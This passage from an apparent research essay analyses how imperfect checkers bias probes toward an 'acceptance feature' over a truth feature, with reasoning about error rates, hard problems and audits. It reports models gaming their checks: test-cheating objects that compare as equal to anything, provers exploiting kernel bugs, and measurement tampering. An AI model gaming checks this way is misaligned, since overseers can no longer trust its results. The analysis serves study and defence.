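A perfect truth feature ties with the acceptance feature only if none of the n labels is wrong. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability of a tie is (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, this is about 37% for 100 labels and 0.7% for 500. The acceptance feature's lead equals the number of wrong labels, which at the same error rate averages 5 for 500 labels and 100 for 10,000. Adding labels therefore increases the wrong candidate's average lead, whereas it would make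 up for random errors.

### Why allowing for noise is not enough

Someone who knows that about 1% of the labels are wrong might keep every candidate that matches at least 98% of them, instead of requiring a perfect match. The truth feature will usually pass, but so will the acceptance feature, and the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

Calculating the odds as if errors were random favours the wrong candidate even more strongly. Suppose 5 of 500 labels are wrong. If the truth feature is the right candidate, five errors occurred, each with a 1% chance. If the acceptance feature is right, there were no errors. Each wrong label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the acceptance feature by 99, and five of them give odds of about 9.5 billion to 1 for the wrong candidate. Random errors would almost never fall on exactly the five claims where a particular rival disagrees with truth, but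 these errors fall there by definition.

A better calculation includes the possibility that the errors occur exactly where the acceptance feature predicts. Both explanations then fit all 500 labels, so the labels don't change the odds between them, and the choice depends entirely on what people believed beforehand.

Knowing the error rate from a separate audit can help a little. If 1% of labels are wrong, a candidate that matches all 500 labels is suspicious, because a perfect truth feature would do so only 0.7% of the time. But real features are imperfect, and an acceptance feature that mispredicts the checker on 1% of claims would match about 495 labels, as would a perfect truth feature.

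A single label from another source can do more to distinguish the truth feature from the acceptance feature. Suppose the checker accepted a program that the acceptance feature classifies as correct and the truth feature classifies as wrong. An expert then finds an input on which the program fails. If such audits are wrong 2% of the time, the expert's finding gives odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the truth feature. The 500 checker labels do not weaken those odds, because they fit both explanations equally well.

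The audited label has to count separately, though. If it is added to the other 500, the acceptance feature matches 500 of 501 labels and truth matches only 496, so the wrong candidate is still chosen.

### Why errors gather on hard problems

Let s be the chance that one attempt at a problem produces a correct solution that the checker accepts, and f the chance that it produces a wrong solution that the checker accepts. The fraction of accepted solutions that are wrong is f/(s + f). In every row of the table, f is 0.1%.

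| Chance of a genuine solution (s) | Wrong share of accepted answers | Average attempts per accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 500 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 909 |

Trying again does not change the wrong share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random. In the notation used here, the chance that it submits a correct answer is

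s/(s + f) × (1 − (1 − s − f)ᴺ)

Only the second factor, the chance that the checker accepts anything, depends on N. In the last row of the table, the checker is almost certain to accept an answer within 10,000 attempts, but the accepted answer is still wrong 91% of the time.

A low average error rate can hide a high error rate on hard problems. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 1,000 problems like those in the first row and 1,000 like those in the last. The checker accepts about 502 answers, of which two are wrong, an error rate of 0.4%. If the developers then let the model retry every hard problem until the checker accepts an answer, they add about 1,000 labels, of which over 900 are wrong.

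Real problem sets vary this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average solve rate of 27% on a set of 128 maths questions, but almost never solved 44 of them.

The argument holds only if f does not shrink along with s, and the evidence suggests that it does not. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested language models as checkers and found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how well the models rejected wrong answers. On hard problems the models rejected more correct answers, often because they compared those answers with their own mistaken solutions. This lowers s and raises the wrong share further. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's false positives, which an automatic check accepts and people reject, were more common on harder benchmarks.

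Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that among programs that passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the extended tests. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Iyengar found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. The two results are compatible because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs but makes subtler mistakes.

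Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as having no false accepts. That is nearly true of a kernel checking honest proofs, but f also has to include mistranslated statements and deliberate exploits. f can also rise during training. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted arithmetic answers that were close to correct, and by about step 50 of training it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave.

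### Which wrong candidate gains

**A weakened theorem statement.** Here f is the chance that the translation has lost part of the claim and the prover can prove what remains. In the earlier example of hard theorems, the wrong share was 10/17, or 59%. More proof attempts cannot help, because the statement stays the same. The errors favour a feature that tracks the weaker claim. If "the maximum is 150" becomes "the expression is at most 150", the label matches a feature for whether the expression can exceed the stated number. The errors may also favour human opinion, because the mistakes that remain after review are the ones people overlook.

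A kernel bug matters mainly if the prover can exploit it, and f can then be close to 1 on every claim the prover cannot settle. If the prover refutes the easy false claims and uses the bug to prove the hard ones, the labels match "true unless easily refuted". If it uses the bug to prove every claim, a feature that classifies all claims as true gets a perfect score.

A weak test suite rejects programs that fail on ordinary inputs but accepts some that fail only in special cases. The resulting labels favour a feature for "works on typical inputs". They may also favour a feature for human opinion, because the mistakes that the tests miss tend to be subtle and people may miss them too.

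The acceptance feature gains in all three cases. The other winners differ, so removing the acceptance feature from the list would not be enough.

### Do models contain an acceptance feature?

One objection is that a model may not represent what a checker would accept, or may represent it less clearly than truth. A feature that represented it only weakly would predict the checker's verdicts badly, so it would do worse than the truth feature on most labels.

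How clear the acceptance feature has to be depends on the error rate. Suppose the truth feature is right on 98% of claims, and its mistakes are unrelated to the checker's. If 1% of labels are wrong, the truth feature matches about 97% of the labels, so the acceptance feature has to match more than 97% to be chosen instead. If 10% are wrong, it has to match more than about 88%. If half are wrong, as in the middle row of the table, it only has to do better than guessing. The reply is therefore much stronger for easy claims than for hard ones.

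The most direct evidence comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026). They trained coding models on contest problems with incomplete tests that a program could cheat, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They showed a 14-billion-parameter model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task and whether the tests would accept it. They could read both assessments from the model's activations before it answered, with an AUROC of 0.86 for correctness and 0.90 for acceptance.

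These scores measure how well the activations predict the model's written assessments, as graded by two other AI models, rather than actual correctness or acceptance. The question also mentioned the tests, which may have made the acceptance feature more prominent. Still, removing these two directions and a third, for reasoning about exploits, reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, so the model probably used them. Acceptance could be read from the activations about 120 training steps before the model began to cheat regularly, so an acceptance feature can exist in a model whose behaviour still looks honest.

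When Beigi and colleagues switched to complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's recognition of the loopholes hardly changed. That recognition did fade when the model was trained with random rewards. Fixing a checker after training may therefore leave in place the feature that tracks what the old checker accepted.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can pick a wrong candidate that is neither a random word nor an explicit opinion. In one experiment, the prompt gave examples in which a character named Alice identified the topics of texts. She was right except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting weights, and almost half of them predicted her wrong answers about companies, though they worked well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly found the correct topics.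 Alice resembles a checker that is reliable except on one kind of claim, but the prompt explained her habit, whereas a checker's faults normally have to be learned.

Farquhar and colleagues also expect many such rivals, because features that represent the beliefs of different groups and famous people help a model predict internet text.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide the best counterevidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. On sums, for example, the models learned to accept answers whose first digit was one too high when the prompt contained Bob. They trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the model's output matches the truth, and tested them on Bob prompts.

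In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. In later layers, the probes sometimes tracked the model's wrong output instead.

This shows that training a model to give wrong answers need not erase or hide the truth. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters and still needed the truth to answer Alice's prompts, and the probes were trained on correct labels. When Mallen and colleagues instead trained probes on Bob's wrong answers, the probes did not predict the correct answers the model gave on Alice's prompts. They had presumably learned Bob's rule, as one would expect from systematically wrong labels.

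Later work is less encouraging. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer maths and film questions, then asked each model whether its own answers were correct. Lu computed a direction on one subject by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, then tested it on the other subject. The tests used only answers that the model had confidently misjudged. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87).

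The labels in Lu's study were correct, so a wrong candidate can be chosen even without label errors. However, Lu chose cases in which the model's judgement had failed, and a model cannot represent an answer it has not learned or worked out. For the hardest claims, there may be no truth feature, and the best candidate may be a feature that tracks the model's own judgement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) makes the related point that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

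A model's training seems to affect which feature is more prominent. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on conversations with an ally followed the prescribed answer in models that had learned to lie reliably to rivals. Probes trained the same way mostly followed the truth in two models that had learned only to give rivals the same answer every time, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

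The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified negated facts almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked on them in the middle layers. Mallen and colleagues had trouble in later layers, so the middle layers are the best place to look. Looking there does not guarantee finding the right candidate, because Beigi and colleagues could read correctness at around layer 22 and acceptance only slightly later, at around layer 28.

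The reply is plausible if the model was never trained against the checker. If it was, especially with rewards for hard problems, the candidates should include an acceptance feature.

### Labels from a different checker

A second checker helps if it fails on different claims, because the feature for acceptance by the first checker then no longer matches every label. If the second checker repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, as in the earlier example of two checks, keeping only the labels they agree on raises the chance that truth ties with that feature over 500 labels from 0.7% to 22%. But this discards the claims the checkers disagree on, which are the most useful to audit.

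This method requires building and running another checker, and it adds some false rejects. It fails if the checkers share their faults. It can also fail if the model was trained against both checkers and has a feature for what gets past both.

Language models are often poor second checkers for each other. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to competition problems from MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests written by language models concentrate on the kinds of mistakes those models make and often miss the kinds humans make.

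Adding judges can make the labels worse. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of accepting any right answer. Two thirds of wrong answers never fool a judge, and each of the rest has a 60% chance of fooling any given judge. One judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A majority vote among many judges accepts nearly all the right answers and 33% of the wrong ones. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 82% to 75%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for this effect on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

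### Audits of disputed claims

At a 1% error rate, an auditor who picks labels at random has to check 100 on average to find a wrong one. Auditing only the claims on which the leading candidates disagree is much quicker. Some disagreements will come from a feature's mistakes rather than the checker's, so it is safer to audit several of these claims.

Each audit may still take a lot of work. Finding an input that breaks a program might take minutes, but checking a formal theorem can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions. The audit must also be independent of both candidates, so if one of them represents human opinion, the audit has to use evidence such as a failing input or an explicit counterexample.

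People cannot audit some claims. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) calls this the core difficulty in a related problem, where an AI may interfere with the measurements people use to judge its work. People do not understand the cases that matter most, so they cannot label even a small sample of them correctly.

### Planted claims that are known to be false

Another option is to plant false claims by changing a constant in a true theorem or putting a bug into a working program, confirm with a counterexample that each claim is false, and send it through the whole process. Whenever the checker accepts a planted claim, the acceptance feature marks it as true, while a truth feature should mark it as false. If the checker accepts 1% of planted claims, 500 of them will produce about five such cases.

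Planted claims are easy to make in large numbers, and people can search for ones that pass the checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which, for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

The method fails when the planted claims differ from the natural errors. A false theorem may be so easy that a model does not cheat on it, and a planted bug may be cruder than the mistakes that usually survive testing. A claim planted after translation cannot reveal translation errors, so the change has to be made in the informal version. Planted false claims reveal only false accepts, so finding false rejects requires claims known to be true, such as programs that solve a task correctly in an unusual way.

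### Leaving the choice open

If two candidates still tie, one can keep both, rely on them where they agree and treat the other claims as undecided. If they disagree on 1% of claims, this gives an answer for the remaining 99%.

Keeping both truth and acceptance as candidates leaves accepted answers to hard problems undecided most often. In the last row of the table, the two disagree on 91% of accepted answers, so almost all of them stay undecided. The method also fails if truth is not among the candidates, because two wrong candidates can agree on a false claim. For example, an incorrect program can pass the tests and also look right to reviewers.
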